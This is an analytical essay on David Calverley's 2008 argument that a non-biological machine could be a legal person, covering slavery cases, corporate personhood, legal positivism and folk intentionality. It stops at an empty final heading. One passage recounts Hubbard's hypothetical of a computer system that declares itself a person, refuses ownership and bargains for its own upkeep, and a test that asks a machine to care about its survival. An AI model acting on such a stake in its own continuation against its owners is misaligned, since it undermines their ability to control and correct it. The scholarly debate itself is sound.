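# David J. Calverley's "Imagining a non-biological machine as a legal person" (2008)

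## The paper and its distinction between humans, persons and property

"Imagining a non-biological machine as a legal person" is an article by the American lawyer David J. Calverley, published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2008. A legal person is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, such as a human being or a corporation. Calverley argued that a machine with certain attributes could in theory be a legal person. He based this on two attributes: intentionality (here, acting deliberately) and autonomy (roughly, governing one's own conduct). He chose the term "non-biological machine" for an artificial intelligence or android, whatever it is made of.

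Calverley was a working litigator. According to the speaker's biography in Calverley (2007), a printed lecture, he graduated from Columbia's law school and had thirty years in private practice, mostly in complex litigation, with clients in environmental law and agricultural biotechnology. By 2005 he also held a research fellowship at Arizona State University's Center for Law, Science and Technology.

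### The versions of the argument

In the acknowledgments of the 2008 article, Calverley names two 2005 conference papers as its main sources. He gave the first in April at a symposium on machine consciousness at the University of Hertfordshire. Its full text appears in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005) of AISB, a British society for research on artificial intelligence. He gave the second at a symposium on machine ethics run by AISB's American counterpart, the AAAI. In his December 2006 lecture at a law colloquium in Florida, he told the audience that he was drawing heavily on the paper that *AI & Society* was about to publish. Two related works followed in 2011, a master's thesis at Arizona State and a chapter called *Legal Rights for Machines* (2011) in a Cambridge volume on machine ethics.

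The article is paywalled, with only its abstract, notes and reference list free to read. The best substitute among the other versions is the thesis, Calverley (2011), *Analytic Functionalism as a Foundation for the Contention that a Non-Biological Machine*. According to its acknowledgments, most of every chapter but one had already been published. The only footnote in its third chapter, on humans, persons and property, reproduces Section 1 of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. One of the 2008 article's two notes contains the same text, which is good evidence that the passage on corporations is much the same in both works.

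The match is less certain for other passages. The Hertfordshire paper has no slavery cases, though the abstract of the AAAI paper mentions slavery and the lecture covers two of the cases. John Locke is not in the article's reference list, so the thesis's remarks on him may be a later addition. The thesis also sets everything within analytic functionalism, a theory that defines mental states by their causes and effects, but the 2008 abstract does not mention it.

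### Human and person

In the lecture, Calverley proposed to keep "human" for members of the species *Homo sapiens* and "person" for legal creations, which may include humans but need not be limited to them. He said the paper begins with this distinction and builds on it.

A year earlier, in the AISB paper, Calverley had preferred to use "person" for conscious beings of any species. That definition would exclude corporations, which nobody takes to be conscious, and would require anyone defending a machine's personhood to prove first that it is conscious. The later definition avoids both problems. But it makes a "person" whatever a legal system has made one, so we can no longer infer anything about what a thing is like from its being called a person.

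Calverley supported the distinction with history. The Latin *persona* first meant an actor's mask, then the guise a man took on, and only later the man himself. The etymology doesn't prove anything about law, but comparing a person to a part in a play helps show that who can be a person is a separate question from who is human. In the thesis Calverley adds that Greek thinkers such as Aristotle denied that slaves and women had souls, and that Athens therefore did not recognise them as legal persons. (He overstates this. In the *Politics* Aristotle says that both have souls, and denies slaves only the capacity to deliberate.) Roman law separated persons from property but allowed degrees of status, and a slave could move from one category to the other.

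The distinction between humans and legal persons also appears in law more recent than Rome's. Middle Templar's *Can a Machine Be a Person* cites *Bebb v The Law Society*, a 1914 English case in which the court upheld the rule that kept women out of legal practice, partly on the ground that a woman who married would cease to exist as a separate legal person. In the thesis, Calverley points to present-day disputes over the fetus and over patients in a persistent vegetative state, and to children, whom courts treat as persons for some purposes and not for others.

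Calverley draws on two older definitions of "person". Locke, in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, reserved the word for intelligent agents "capable of a Law, and Happiness and Misery". The American jurist John Chipman Gray wrote in 1909 that in the strict legal sense a person is anything that can have rights and duties under the law, but he added that the term makes sense only for beings with intelligence and will. Calverley reads this qualification as bringing the human being back into the definition, and concludes that the real task is to work out which attributes are legally relevant.

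That reading seems ungenerous to Gray, and it gives up an argument Calverley could have used. A being doesn't have to belong to a particular species to have intelligence and will. A machine that had both would be a real person under Gray's test, without judges having to pretend. Locke's phrase is harder for a machine to satisfy, because happiness and misery are feelings, and Calverley hoped to leave feelings out of the question.

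### The slavery cases

Calverley's main legal evidence that being human is distinct from being a person is slavery, where courts dealt with people who were plainly human but whose legal standing was unclear. He claims that these cases were decided by positive law, meaning law laid down by some authority, rather than by the slave's humanity.

The first is *Somerset v. Stewart*. James Somerset, whom Charles Stewart claimed as a runaway slave, sought a writ of habeas corpus in London to stop Stewart from shipping him to Jamaica for sale. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice of King's Bench, freed him on June 22, 1772. In the text that House Divided's *1772 Somerset Case* reproduces, Mansfield held slavery to be "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", and England had no such law. Calverley draws the natural inference that the result might have been different under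 other statutes.

The wording of the judgment is somewhat uncertain. Wiecek (1974), in *Somerset*, uses the law reporter Capel Lofft's version but notes that others exist. Wiecek also finds that the judgment settled only two narrow points: a master could not seize a slave and remove him from England against his will, and a slave could get a writ of habeas corpus to prevent it. But Lofft's text does support Calverley. In it, Mansfield says outright that only positive law, and no moral or political reason, could introduce slavery.

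The trouble is that Mansfield demanded positive law because Somerset was a man, and because holding a man as property was odious. An owner who landed a horse at Bristol needed no statute to keep it, but Stewart needed one to keep Somerset. Somerset's humanity therefore mattered in the case, because it made freedom the default, which only positive law could overturn. Wiecek reads the opinion as suggesting that slavery, wherever it existed, was in derogation of natural rights. For a machine the default is property, so the absence of positive law that freed Somerset would leave the machine as property.

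Somerset also obtained a writ that brought his captor before King's Bench. In the thesis, Calverley lists the classical marks of a legal person as holding rights, owning property, and being able to sue and be sued, so Somerset already had one of them. It would be more accurate to call him a person for some purposes, whose remaining rights were in dispute, than a non-person whom the court turned into a person.

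The second case is *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), and Calverley's account of it does not match the opinion. In the thesis he writes that Chief Justice Roger Taney refused Scott the protection of the Constitution because the meaning of "person" did not include slaves when the Constitution was adopted. In the lecture he called the rationale "identical" to that of *Somerset*.

Scott had sued in a federal court, which could hear the case only if he and John Sandford were citizens of different states. Sandford objected that Scott, as a descendant of enslaved Africans, could not be a citizen of Missouri. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, Taney therefore asked whether such a descendant could become a member of the political community and have a citizen's rights, including the right to sue in federal court. He answered no. He was interpreting the word "citizen", and he accepted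 that black people were persons, writing that two clauses of the Constitution pointed to the black population as "a separate class of persons".

The ruling depended on race, not on anyone's status as property. Taney applied it to free black people as well as to slaves, "whether emancipated or not". As evidence he cited colonial statutes from Maryland and Massachusetts that penalised marriage between the races and made no exception for free black people. He contrasted black people with Native Americans, whom he said Congress could naturalise like any other foreigners. Calverley, relying on the legal historian Mark Tushnet, held that race played only a small part in the legal discussion of slavery and that the theory behind it concerned status as property. Even if that is true in general, the most famous American slavery case is a counterexample.

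The two rationales also differed. Mansfield found no law on the point and ruled for the slave on that basis. Taney found that the Constitution did not define "citizens", and interpreted the word according to what he took to be the prejudices of the founding generation. The dissenters were closer to Mansfield. According to Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, Justice Benjamin Curtis cited evidence that slavery had legal standing only in state law. The dissenters also pointed out that five states had let African Americans vote when the Constitution was adopted, which made them citizens.

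Part of Calverley's point holds up. Taney claimed not to be judging whether the laws were just, only applying the Constitution as its framers had meant it. He even granted that the plain words of the Declaration of Independence would seem to cover the whole human family. Scott was human, but he still lost because of how Taney read positive law.

But the opinion conflicts with Calverley's treatment of property, his third term, as the opposite of person. On his view, a machine shown to be a person could no longer be owned. The official summary of *Dred Scott* describes the Constitution as treating slaves as "persons whom it was morally lawful to deal in as articles of property", which made them both persons and property in law. Corporations are also both, since they hold rights and shareholders own them. A court could therefore grant a machine some of a person's rights without ending its owner's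 title to it. This matters for the conflict Calverley foresaw in the lecture, in which a company defends its investment in an intelligent machine much as a cotton grower of 1820 would have defended an investment in slaves.

### The corporation

The slavery cases show at most that being human is not enough to make someone a legal person. A machine could be a legal person only if being human is not required, and Calverley turned to the corporation to show that it isn't.

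Calverley's early example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). The British crown had chartered the college in 1769. After the elections of 1816, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *American Constitutionalism*, New Hampshire's new Republican government tried to take control of it by creating a board of overseers that the governor would appoint. The old trustees objected and won, because the Court held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbade the state to impair it. In the Court's opinion, Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", with only the properties that its charter confers or its existence requires.

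Calverley uses the Dartmouth College case to show a group of trustees acting as one body and holding land. That is fair, though the dispute was about contracts and did not depend on whether a college is a person. Others have also relied on Marshall's two-sentence description. According to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), earlier scholarship has found "talismanic meaning" in it.

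Calverley takes the fiction theory of the corporation from this period. On his account, Locke had treated the person as an owner, first of his own labour and then of what he produced with it. State charters let corporations own property, and because owners were persons, the law classed corporations as persons too, as a deliberate fiction. On this theory, a corporation has only the rights the state has given it.

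The aggregate theory came after the Civil War. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process, or to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. Its authors wrote it for freed slaves, but corporations invoked it as well, and the courts agreed that "person" was broad enough to cover them. The reasoning was that a corporation is just a number of individual people who have joined together for some purpose, and that they do not lose their rights by joining. (The same section makes everyone born in the country and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen, which reversed Taney. It uses "citizen" and "person" for different things, as Calverley's account of *Dred Scott* does not.)

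Calverley does not say which theory should apply to a machine, and the choice makes a large difference. The aggregate theory does not support personhood for a machine, because a corporation gets its standing from the humans who compose it, and no humans compose a machine. The fiction theory could support it, because a legislature can treat an android as a person just as it does a college. But under that theory the machine has no claim to personhood. It becomes a person only if and when somebody finds it convenient to grant that status, regardless of its intelligence.

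Calverley writes in the thesis that, with androids, the distinction between "human" and "person" lets us avoid relying on the fiction. He follows the philosopher Amélie Rorty, who asked in 1976 whether something counts as a person because it looks like us, is made of the same stuff, or functions as we do. Rorty thought that if robots ever came to be considered persons, part of the argument would be that they function as we do. Calverley saw the task as finding the attributes that show this.

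The cases establish that a legal person need not be human, but they leave open which non-humans qualify. Calverley allows that a mountain can be a legal person for limited purposes, though it has no intentions and does not govern itself. If positive law can grant personhood to a mountain and deny full standing to a man, it is not obvious why a machine's ability to act deliberately should matter in court. Calverley thought it should because of his view of what law is and whom it addresses.

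## Legal positivism, natural law and what the law requires of a person

Some legal theorists hold that a legal person needs no particular qualities, because lawmakers can give rights and duties to anything. Others hold that it must have certain mental capacities. Calverley takes a position between these two, arguing that lawmakers decide what counts as a legal person but rely on ideas from outside the law, including the everyday idea of a person.

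### Does a legal person need any qualities?

Calverley associates the first view with Hans Kelsen and Richard Tur, both legal positivists, who hold that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as commands or accepted rules, and not on its moral merit. On this view, legal rights are whatever the law says they are. Calverley quotes a summary by Margaret Davies and Ngaire Naffine, who conclude that a person needs no minimum level of intelligence and that wherever there is a legal right, there is a person to hold it. A machine would become a person as soon as a statute or a court gave it a right. Calverley compares this to Humpty Dumpty's claim that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean.

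The view fits existing law. English admiralty law lets a claimant sue a ship, and various legal systems have recognised idols, spirits and the dead as persons. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, adds temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. But the view is of little use to a legislator deciding whether to make a machine a person, because it implies only that she can.

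Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposed a test of capacity. The article opens with a university computer system that announces that it is a person, refuses to be anyone's property, and offers 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. To pass Hubbard's test, such a system would have to show that it can interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication. It would also have to show that it has a sense of being a self, with a plan for its life that it cares about achieving, and that it can live with other persons in a community based on at least mutual self-interest.

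The life plan is probably the hardest of these for a machine. A thermostat has a goal, but it doesn't care whether the room gets warm. Hubbard requires a machine to care about its own survival and to have some purpose beyond surviving, however modest. John Rawls imagined a man whose great pleasure was counting blades of grass on geometrically shaped lawns, and Hubbard thinks a machine with a pleasure like that would qualify. The test is based only on behaviour and leaves open what self-consciousness is.

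Hubbard defends the test on grounds of consistency. Humans own animals but refuse to be owned, and they justify the difference by their capacity for complex thought and selfhood. If a machine had the same capacities, it would be arbitrary to deny it ownership of itself without a very good independent reason. One such reason Hubbard takes seriously is that machines might replace humans as the dominant species. Hubbard gives less weight to the complaint that a company deserves a return on the machine it paid for, since the machine could pay back the cost of making it.

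Corporations would fail this test, because they think and act only through humans. Hubbard accepts this and uses it to explain why their rights are so limited: they can own property, but they cannot vote, and their owners can sell or dissolve them more or less at will. So the test is for one right, self-ownership, and not for legal personhood in general. Calverley conflated the two. Self-ownership plausibly requires certain capacities, but legal personhood does not, since ships and rivers can be legal persons.

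Calverley grants in the thesis that under a theory like Kelsen's, lawmakers could define a legal person as anything they chose. He then cites the legal theorist Frederick Schauer for the contrasting view that law is a limited domain that draws on outside factors to define its concepts. If law works like that, we can fill in the concept of a person from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Calverley's standard is what most people would accept if asked what it means to be a legal person. The 2008 article's reference list includes both Kelsen and Schauer, so the article probably draws this contrast too.

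A legislature can take the word "person" from ordinary speech without being bound by its ordinary meaning, and can extend it to cover a ship. The everyday idea has real influence only where the law uses the word without defining it and a judge has to decide what it covers. That does happen, and the everyday idea can then give the judge a starting point.

### Commands, rules and morality

Calverley thought, based on theories of what law is, that such a judge should start from the ability to reason. His survey of these theories appears in the 2005 AISB paper and again, nearly word for word, in the thesis. It may not be in the 2008 article, whose reference list includes John Austin, Kelsen and Joseph Raz but not H. L. A. Hart, John Finnis, Lon Fuller or Ronald Dworkin. Hart was already part of the argument in 2005, and he reappears in the reference list of *Legal Rights for Machines* in 2011.

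The positivist half of the survey begins with Jeremy Bentham, who thought natural rights were nonsense and separated what the law is from what it ought to be. His follower Austin described law in 1832 as the command of a sovereign with the power to punish. Austin held that a law has force because citizens can predict what the sovereign will do if they break it.

Hart objected that a threat alone does not create a duty. A gunman who orders a bank clerk to hand over money also makes a credible threat, but the clerk has no duty to obey him. According to Hart, there must be reasons why a sanction properly applies. He traced the validity of laws to a "rule of recognition", a convention among judges and other officials about what counts as law. British judges, for example, accept that an act of Parliament is law. For Raz, law is a social institution that claims legitimate authority to set standards.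 It mediates between people and the reasons that apply to them, so that they need not go back to morality each time they decide how to act.

Natural law is the view that law is necessarily tied to morality or to human nature and reason. Its best-known slogan is that an unjust law is no law. In the passages that Calverley discusses, Thomas Aquinas calls law a rule and measure of acts and says that reason supplies the measure. For Aquinas, all creatures are subject to God's eternal law, but irrational ones only in that causes act on them. Rational creatures can also know the law and act on it. Natural law is their share in the eternal law, and its first precept is to do good and shun evil. Human law exists partly because only force and fear will restrain some people who are prone to vice.

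Modern natural law writers rely less on God. Finnis starts from a set of basic goods, none ranked above the others, and from principles of practical reasonableness for choosing between them. In his view, law binds people because it coordinates them so that they can reach these goods. Fuller argued that the function of law is to subject human conduct to rules, and that it can do this only if it has an internal morality, which requires, for instance, that its rules be public and possible to obey. For Dworkin, legal principles are moral propositions grounded in past official acts such as statutes and precedents, so a judge has to make moral judgments to find out what the law is.

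The disagreement would matter most for a machine if no statute or precedent covered its case. A judge who followed Hart would conclude that existing law did not settle the case and that she had to use her discretion. A judge who followed Dworkin would ask which moral principle best explained the old decisions about slaves, wives and corporations, and whether that principle applied to the machine. If it did, she could find that the machine had been entitled to its rights even before she ruled.

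### The argument from guidance

Calverley admitted that his survey was greatly oversimplified. He needed it for a single point on which he thought both traditions agreed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Positivists and natural lawyers both treat law as a system of rules by which people govern their conduct.
2. Rules can guide only those who can understand them, think about them and act accordingly.
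3. Law therefore presupposes practical reasoners, meaning agents that can weigh reasons and guide their conduct by them.
4. Humans are fit subjects of law because they have this ability, and not because of their biology.
5. A machine that had the ability would be a fit subject of law too.

The first three steps seem fairly secure. Even Austin, who emphasized punishment so strongly, described law as rules "laid down for the guidance of an intelligent being". Fuller's demand that people be able to obey the rules makes sense only if they can also understand them.

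Step four brings in the machine, which Calverley's own sources did not do. He took the idea of the practical reasoner from the law professor Stephen Morse and from Michael Gazzaniga and Megan Steven, who wrote about neuroscience and the law. The AISB paper quotes Morse as saying that "only human beings are fully intentional creatures". Gazzaniga and Steven say that responsibility is not found in the brain, and that people ascribe it to one another as a matter of social choice. Calverley picked these writers partly because of their influence. Morse had presented his ideas to the President's Council on Bioethics in September 2004, and Gazzaniga was a member of the council. Calverley acknowledged that not every philosopher of law agreed with them.

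Calverley took the restriction to humans as a description of the world so far, which a future machine could make obsolete. This is a fair way to treat Morse, because if reasoning is what matters, being human matters only while nothing else can reason. It works less well for Gazzaniga and Steven, because if responsibility is a social choice, a society could withhold it from a machine that reasons perfectly well, which returns the argument to Kelsen's position.

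Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that reasoning is necessary for legal personhood. Ships, idols and newborn babies can be legal persons, though none of them reason. Calverley could reply that a human acts for each of them, such as a shipowner, a temple's manager or a parent, so the law still has a reasoner to guide. But then the reasoner and the person are different beings. By the same logic, a machine that couldn't reason could be a person if it had a human guardian, and in the thesis Calverley allows that a guardian might bring the machine's claim.

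Another argument for treating infants as persons is that they belong to a group whose mature members can reason. This argument doesn't apply to idols, but the AISB paper suggests that a machine might qualify for rights in this way.

A New York court came close to requiring a similar ability. In 2013, as Chesterman recounts, the Nonhuman Rights Project sued on behalf of four captive chimpanzees, arguing that they were autonomous and self-aware. The court did not dispute this, but it rejected the claim because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, and it held that rights such as liberty come with duties attached. Chesterman finds this a curious reason, since infants and people in a coma cannot bear duties either. A court in a parallel case answered that such people are still human beings, which he calls circular. A machine that could follow the law would have a better case than a chimpanzee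 under the first ruling but not under the second.

The ability to reason isn't sufficient for legal personhood either. Enslaved adults could understand and obey rules, and so could the wives of whom William Blackstone wrote that husband and wife are one person, "and the husband is that person". The law punished these people for disobedience while denying them many of a person's rights. Those laws were unjust, but that is a moral objection and does not follow from the fact that law guides conduct. Calverley also needs a further premise, because the ability to follow rules makes a being fit to have duties, while a legal person usually has rights as well.

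So practical reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a legal person. The argument is still a good reply to the claim that law, by its nature, could never apply to a machine. It also gives lawmakers a reason to treat a reasoning machine differently from a ship, since they could address rules to the machine itself. Calverley's conclusion in the AISB paper is only a little stronger. He says the law would not apply to such a machine automatically but would at some point have to accommodate it.

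### What each tradition would say about a conscious machine

Calverley also asked how each tradition would respond if somebody built a conscious machine. He thought a positivist would probably say that society will decide what status to give it, preferably after an open debate that considers the moral issues. He compared this to the mostly utilitarian and pragmatic positions people take on animal rights. A natural law theorist could argue that the machine has intrinsic rights, which do not depend on anyone granting them.

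Several natural-law arguments count against legal personhood for machines. In the thesis, Calverley credits Grotius and Locke with the idea that people have rights because they are human beings, which excludes machines. He also notes there that, if God creates each human soul directly, as the Catholic view holds, an android without such a soul could never be the moral equal of a human. In the AISB paper, he concedes that a strict reading of classical natural rights theory would let people create conscious machines and exploit them, so long as the machines counted as property and had safeguards to stop them from running out of control. A natural-law argument supports personhood for a machine only if it bases rights on a capacity such as reason or consciousness, and in that form it is much like Hubbard's argument.

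The positivist answer raises the worry that society might decide badly. In the lecture, Calverley said that adding a moral dimension takes us beyond strictly positive law, and he asked, without answering, whether a court may let moral considerations affect its rulings. Positivism is a theory of what the law is, so a positivist can still consistently say that a statute permitting the enslavement of conscious machines is both valid and wicked.

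Calverley thought both traditions still had to find a legally relevant characteristic that people now regard as purely human and that a machine might also have. Finding one could settle the matter for a natural law theorist who bases rights on capacities, while a positivist would treat it as one consideration in the debate.

### Whether states should make machines persons

Chesterman has no doubt that states could grant AI legal personality. He thinks that what legislators and judges do fits best with the theories on which a corporation is a person because the state says so, and that these theories could also cover AI. In the 2020 article, he concludes that the arguments for granting AI personality are insufficient. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, a draft book chapter from January, Chesterman (2026) argues more firmly that most legal systems could grant it, that none has to, and that all should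 refrain for now.

His reasons depend on why anyone would want machines to be persons. One motive is convenience. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman replies that the gaps in existing liability law are often overstated, and that the change would encourage companies to shift risk onto their machines. The 2026 chapter points out that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay the damages, and the car might own nothing. The chapter argues instead for traceable code, strict duties of oversight and a requirement that companies set aside money to cover possible harm.

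This is a good case against electronic persons as a way of handling liability, but it doesn't address Calverley's argument, which bases a machine's claim to personhood on its attributes rather than on anyone's convenience. Against claims of that kind, Chesterman cites what Neil Richards and William Smart call the android fallacy, the habit of attributing human qualities to machines that look or talk like us. In experiments, people did this more readily when the machine merely had a name. This is a reason to distrust our first impressions of a machine, but not to deny personhood to one that really has those qualities.

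Chesterman comes close to granting this. He notes that some writers admit the only basis for refusing machines legal personhood may be a preference for our own species. If machines become so sophisticated that this is our strongest defence, he writes, "the problem may not be their legal status but our own".

A 2024 Utah statute bars the state's public bodies from recognising an artificial intelligence as a legal person, however well it reasons. On a positivist view, that settles the question for Utah's own law. But no state statute can override the meaning of "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment, and the main claim of Calverley's thesis is that a machine could be a person under that amendment. The Constitution does not define the word, so if a federal court ever heard a case about a machine, the judges would have to interpret it. They might well use the everyday idea of a person, as Calverley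 wanted.

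## Intentional action and the comparison with corporations

An agent acts intentionally when it weighs reasons and acts on them, so Calverley had to show that a machine could do this. He makes the case most fully in the thesis, but the lecture has the same main parts: a psychological model of intentional action, a comparison with corporations, and a prediction about how judges and juries would treat a machine that seemed to act deliberately.

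### Two meanings of "intentionality"

Since Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, philosophers have used "intentionality" to mean the capacity of thoughts to be about something. In Calverley's example, the belief that the White House is in Washington is about both the White House and Washington. A person can have this belief even while asleep. In law and in ordinary speech, doing something intentionally means doing it deliberately. Calverley intends this second meaning, and he quotes the philosopher Paul Churchland's warning that it has nothing to do with the first.

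The warning is fair about the word, but it exaggerates how separate acting deliberately is from having mental states that are about something. To act deliberately, you have to want something and believe that your act will achieve it, and beliefs and desires are always about something. A machine whose internal states were about nothing would have no beliefs or desires, so it could not act deliberately. Calverley therefore still needs an answer to philosophers who deny that a computer's states can mean anything.

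### The folk model

Calverley's account of deliberate action comes from experiments that the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 1997 on what ordinary people mean by "intentionally". Malle and Nelson (2003) describe the results in *Judging Mens Rea*. When 159 undergraduates explained what it means to do something intentionally, 51% of their definitions mentioned an intention or decision, 39% a belief about the act or its effects, 27% a desire for some outcome, and 23% awareness of the act while doing it, but nobody mentioned all four.

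Skill affected whether people judged an act intentional, although nobody had mentioned it. In one story, a novice at darts hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and then misses badly. Most students (77%) agreed that he wanted to hit it, but only 16% said he hit it intentionally. When he hit it twice in a row, 55% said that even the first hit was intentional. In another story, a character named David tosses a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a movie. When the story said that he wanted to go and knew that tails meant going, 81% said he tried to get tails, but only 3% said he got tails intentionally. When it added that he had learned to control the coin, 76% said he got tails intentionally.

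In the resulting model, a desire and a belief together produce an intention. An act is intentional if the agent does it because of the intention, has the skill to do it, and is aware of doing it. Suppose an android waters a neighbour's tomato plants:

1. It wants the plants to survive a heatwave.
2. It believes that watering them will keep them alive.
3. It therefore decides to water them this evening.
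4. It can reliably carry a full can and pour it over the roots.
5. While it pours, it knows that it is watering the plants.

If the android trips and the watering can empties over the plants, they get the water that the android meant to give them. But the android has not watered them intentionally, because it used no skill and did not know what it was doing. People judge human accidents in the same way. Malle and Nelson told 72 students about a woman who plans to annoy a colleague by phoning at six in the morning. In one version, she makes the call. In the other, she dials her mother's number and a switchboard error connects her to the colleague. On a scale from 0 to 7, the students' blame for the call was 5.7 when it was intentional and 1.5 when it was accidental, but their blame for the original intention hardly changed.

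The model also distinguishes intending from wanting. You can want anything, including good weather, but you can intend only your own actions. An intention normally results from reasoning and commits you to acting. Calverley thought intention was the stage that mattered legally, because action begins there.

The model has reasonable empirical support. In Malle and Knobe's first study, people largely agreed on how intentional 20 behaviours were, and giving them a definition made no difference. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports the same pattern in two preregistered replications, with 46 and 817 participants.

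These studies examined how people use the concepts, though, and their stories were about human beings. Malle and Knobe (2001) explicitly set aside the question of what desires and intentions really are. So the model can help predict whether people would describe an android as acting intentionally, but it can't establish whether they would be right.

Calverley concludes that if a machine could form an intention from a belief and a desire, and act on it, there would be no theoretical reason why an average person could not view it as a legal person. This conclusion is too hasty, because we treat our cats as having beliefs and desires without thinking that they have constitutional rights. The law professor Lawrence Solum makes this point in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), an essay Calverley used heavily. Solum adds that cats might get those rights if they could talk and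 demanded them. He thinks a machine would need to show intelligence of a human kind, above all in its use of language.

### Moral judgement and legal definitions

Calverley noticed that people's moral opinion of an act affects whether they call it intentional, which complicates the everyday concept. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. (Calverley cites another of Knobe's papers from that year.) Some participants read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman doesn't care about the environment and starts the program to make money. Both effects follow. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

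In both stories, the chairman foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it. Yet according to Knobe's later summary of the results, 82% of those who read the first story said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

Calverley thought this had implications for a purely positivist view of law, which separates what the law is from morality. If the law takes its idea of intentional action from everyday thought, where that idea is partly moral, then a judge who applies it has to make a moral judgement. Calverley suggested that ordinary people may be closer to a natural rights view than positivists suppose, and that designers of machines may have to take this into account.

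A positivist can reasonably reply that people's use of "intentionally" in this way is a social fact, and that a legislature can adopt a word that calls for moral judgement, such as "cruel", without making the validity of its statutes depend on morality. The experiment also provides no evidence about whether anyone has natural rights.

The finding is more awkward for Calverley's own test. An android might foresee that its action will affect a garden as a side effect, and be indifferent to that. People would probably say that it acted intentionally if it ruined the garden and unintentionally if it improved it. If acting intentionally is part of what makes a machine a person, the same android would look more like a person when it did damage than when it did good.

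Malle and Nelson regard the influence of blame as a bias, and suggest reducing it by having people judge either blame or intentionality but not both. They tried this on only 14 people, so its effectiveness is not well established. Calverley would have done better to rest his test on intention, which he already thought was the part that mattered to the law. According to Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, moral judgement affects whether people say someone acted intentionally, whereas they ascribe an intention according to what they believe about the person's psychology.

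Legal definitions of intent wouldn't give Calverley a clearer test. Malle and Nelson cite a national commission that found 78 different mental states in US federal statutes. They also show that some legal uses of "intent" contradict ordinary ones. If a man shoots at one person and accidentally kills another, American law may treat his intent as "transferred" to the actual victim. A manual of federal jury instructions included the statement that the law assumes everyone intends the natural consequences of their voluntary acts.

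The English case *Hyam v. DPP* (1975) shows how much legal and everyday judgements of intention can differ. Mrs Hyam poured petrol through another woman's letterbox and lit it, and the fire killed the woman's two daughters. Mrs Hyam said she had only meant to frighten the woman into leaving town. The courts convicted her of murder, but 16 of the 20 student groups that discussed a version of the case concluded that she had not killed the girls intentionally.

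Calverley responded that we can't take a definition of intent from a statute or a case and apply it to a machine without working out what it includes. He kept to the common-sense definition because his question was theoretical. That seems right, since statutes define intent to decide who is guilty of what, not who is a person. But some legal definitions would be easier for a machine to meet than the everyday one. For example, if we assume that people intend the natural consequences of what they do, a machine would need very little inner life to count as having intent.

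### Corporations as intentional agents

Calverley admitted that simply asserting that a machine could have intentions is not very convincing, so he turned to corporations as another non-human that might have them. Under the fiction and aggregate theories, a corporation has no mind of its own. The philosopher Peter French disagreed with both theories and argued that a corporation is a moral person with natural rights, partly because it can act intentionally in the everyday sense.

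For French, a moral person must act intentionally, and it must be able to change its habits deliberately once it learns that its past unintentional behaviour caused something good or bad. If a chemical company discovers that its waste is killing fish and rewrites its disposal rules, then on French's view the company itself has learned something and changed what it does. Calverley quotes the second condition but doesn't use it, which is a pity because it would distinguish between a machine that learns from the results of its actions and one that merely reacts, such as a thermostat.

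Thomas Donaldson objected that a corporation cannot have a single unified intention because it is a collection of individuals. He also held that having intentions is not enough for moral agency, meaning the capacity to be morally responsible. Calverley answers only the second point, saying it conflicts with most of the animal rights movement. This is a poor answer because most people in that movement claim that animals deserve moral consideration, not that they are responsible for what they do. In his own chapter on animals, Calverley reports Gary Francione's view that animals are moral subjects without being moral agents, and calls it absurd to charge a cat with the equivalent of manslaughter for killing a mouse.

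Donaldson's objection about unity deserved more attention, but it may not weaken Calverley's argument much. A board can adopt a compromise that no director would have chosen alone, and it still makes sense to say that the company intends to carry it out. Even if Donaldson is right about corporations, his argument depends on the fact that they consist of many people with different aims. An android does not consist of people, so a defender of machine intentions could accept his argument.

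Patricia Werhane's objection applies directly to machines, because she used a computer system as her example of something that can appear to act intentionally without acting on real desires or beliefs. Calverley recognises the point but denies that it is impossible to build a system with real desires and beliefs, and cites John Pollock's theory of artificial agents as a possible design. He also draws on Daniel Dennett, who treats something as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Calverley argues that Werhane has to assume that only felt intentionality counts, and that ordinary intuition does not support this assumption.

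But Werhane doesn't need that assumption. A machine that looked up every response in an enormous table prepared in advance might behave just like someone with beliefs and desires. Yet even under analytic functionalism, Calverley's own theory of mind, it would have neither, because none of its states would have the right causes and effects. This is true whether or not beliefs involve any feeling. So Calverley needs to know what happens inside a machine as well as how it behaves. His appeal to Pollock allows for this, unlike his appeal to popular intuition.

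Another objection is that a corporation can act only because people act for it. The law professor Horst Eidenmüller makes this point in *Robots' Legal Personality* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). Humans sit on company boards and still make the final decisions, "at least for the time being", and the law attributes the boards' decisions to the company. A machine that acted on its own would have no humans making its decisions.

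This limits the analogy but does not defeat it. Corporations still show that the law can attribute intentions to something non-human and hold it responsible for the consequences, but not that something non-human can form an intention without humans supplying the beliefs and desires. Calverley most needed French to establish this last point, and he would have to support it with evidence about machines instead. Eidenmüller's qualification also matters, because if companies began leaving final decisions to machines, the law would already be attributing a machine's choices to a legal person.

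### Is functional intentionality enough?

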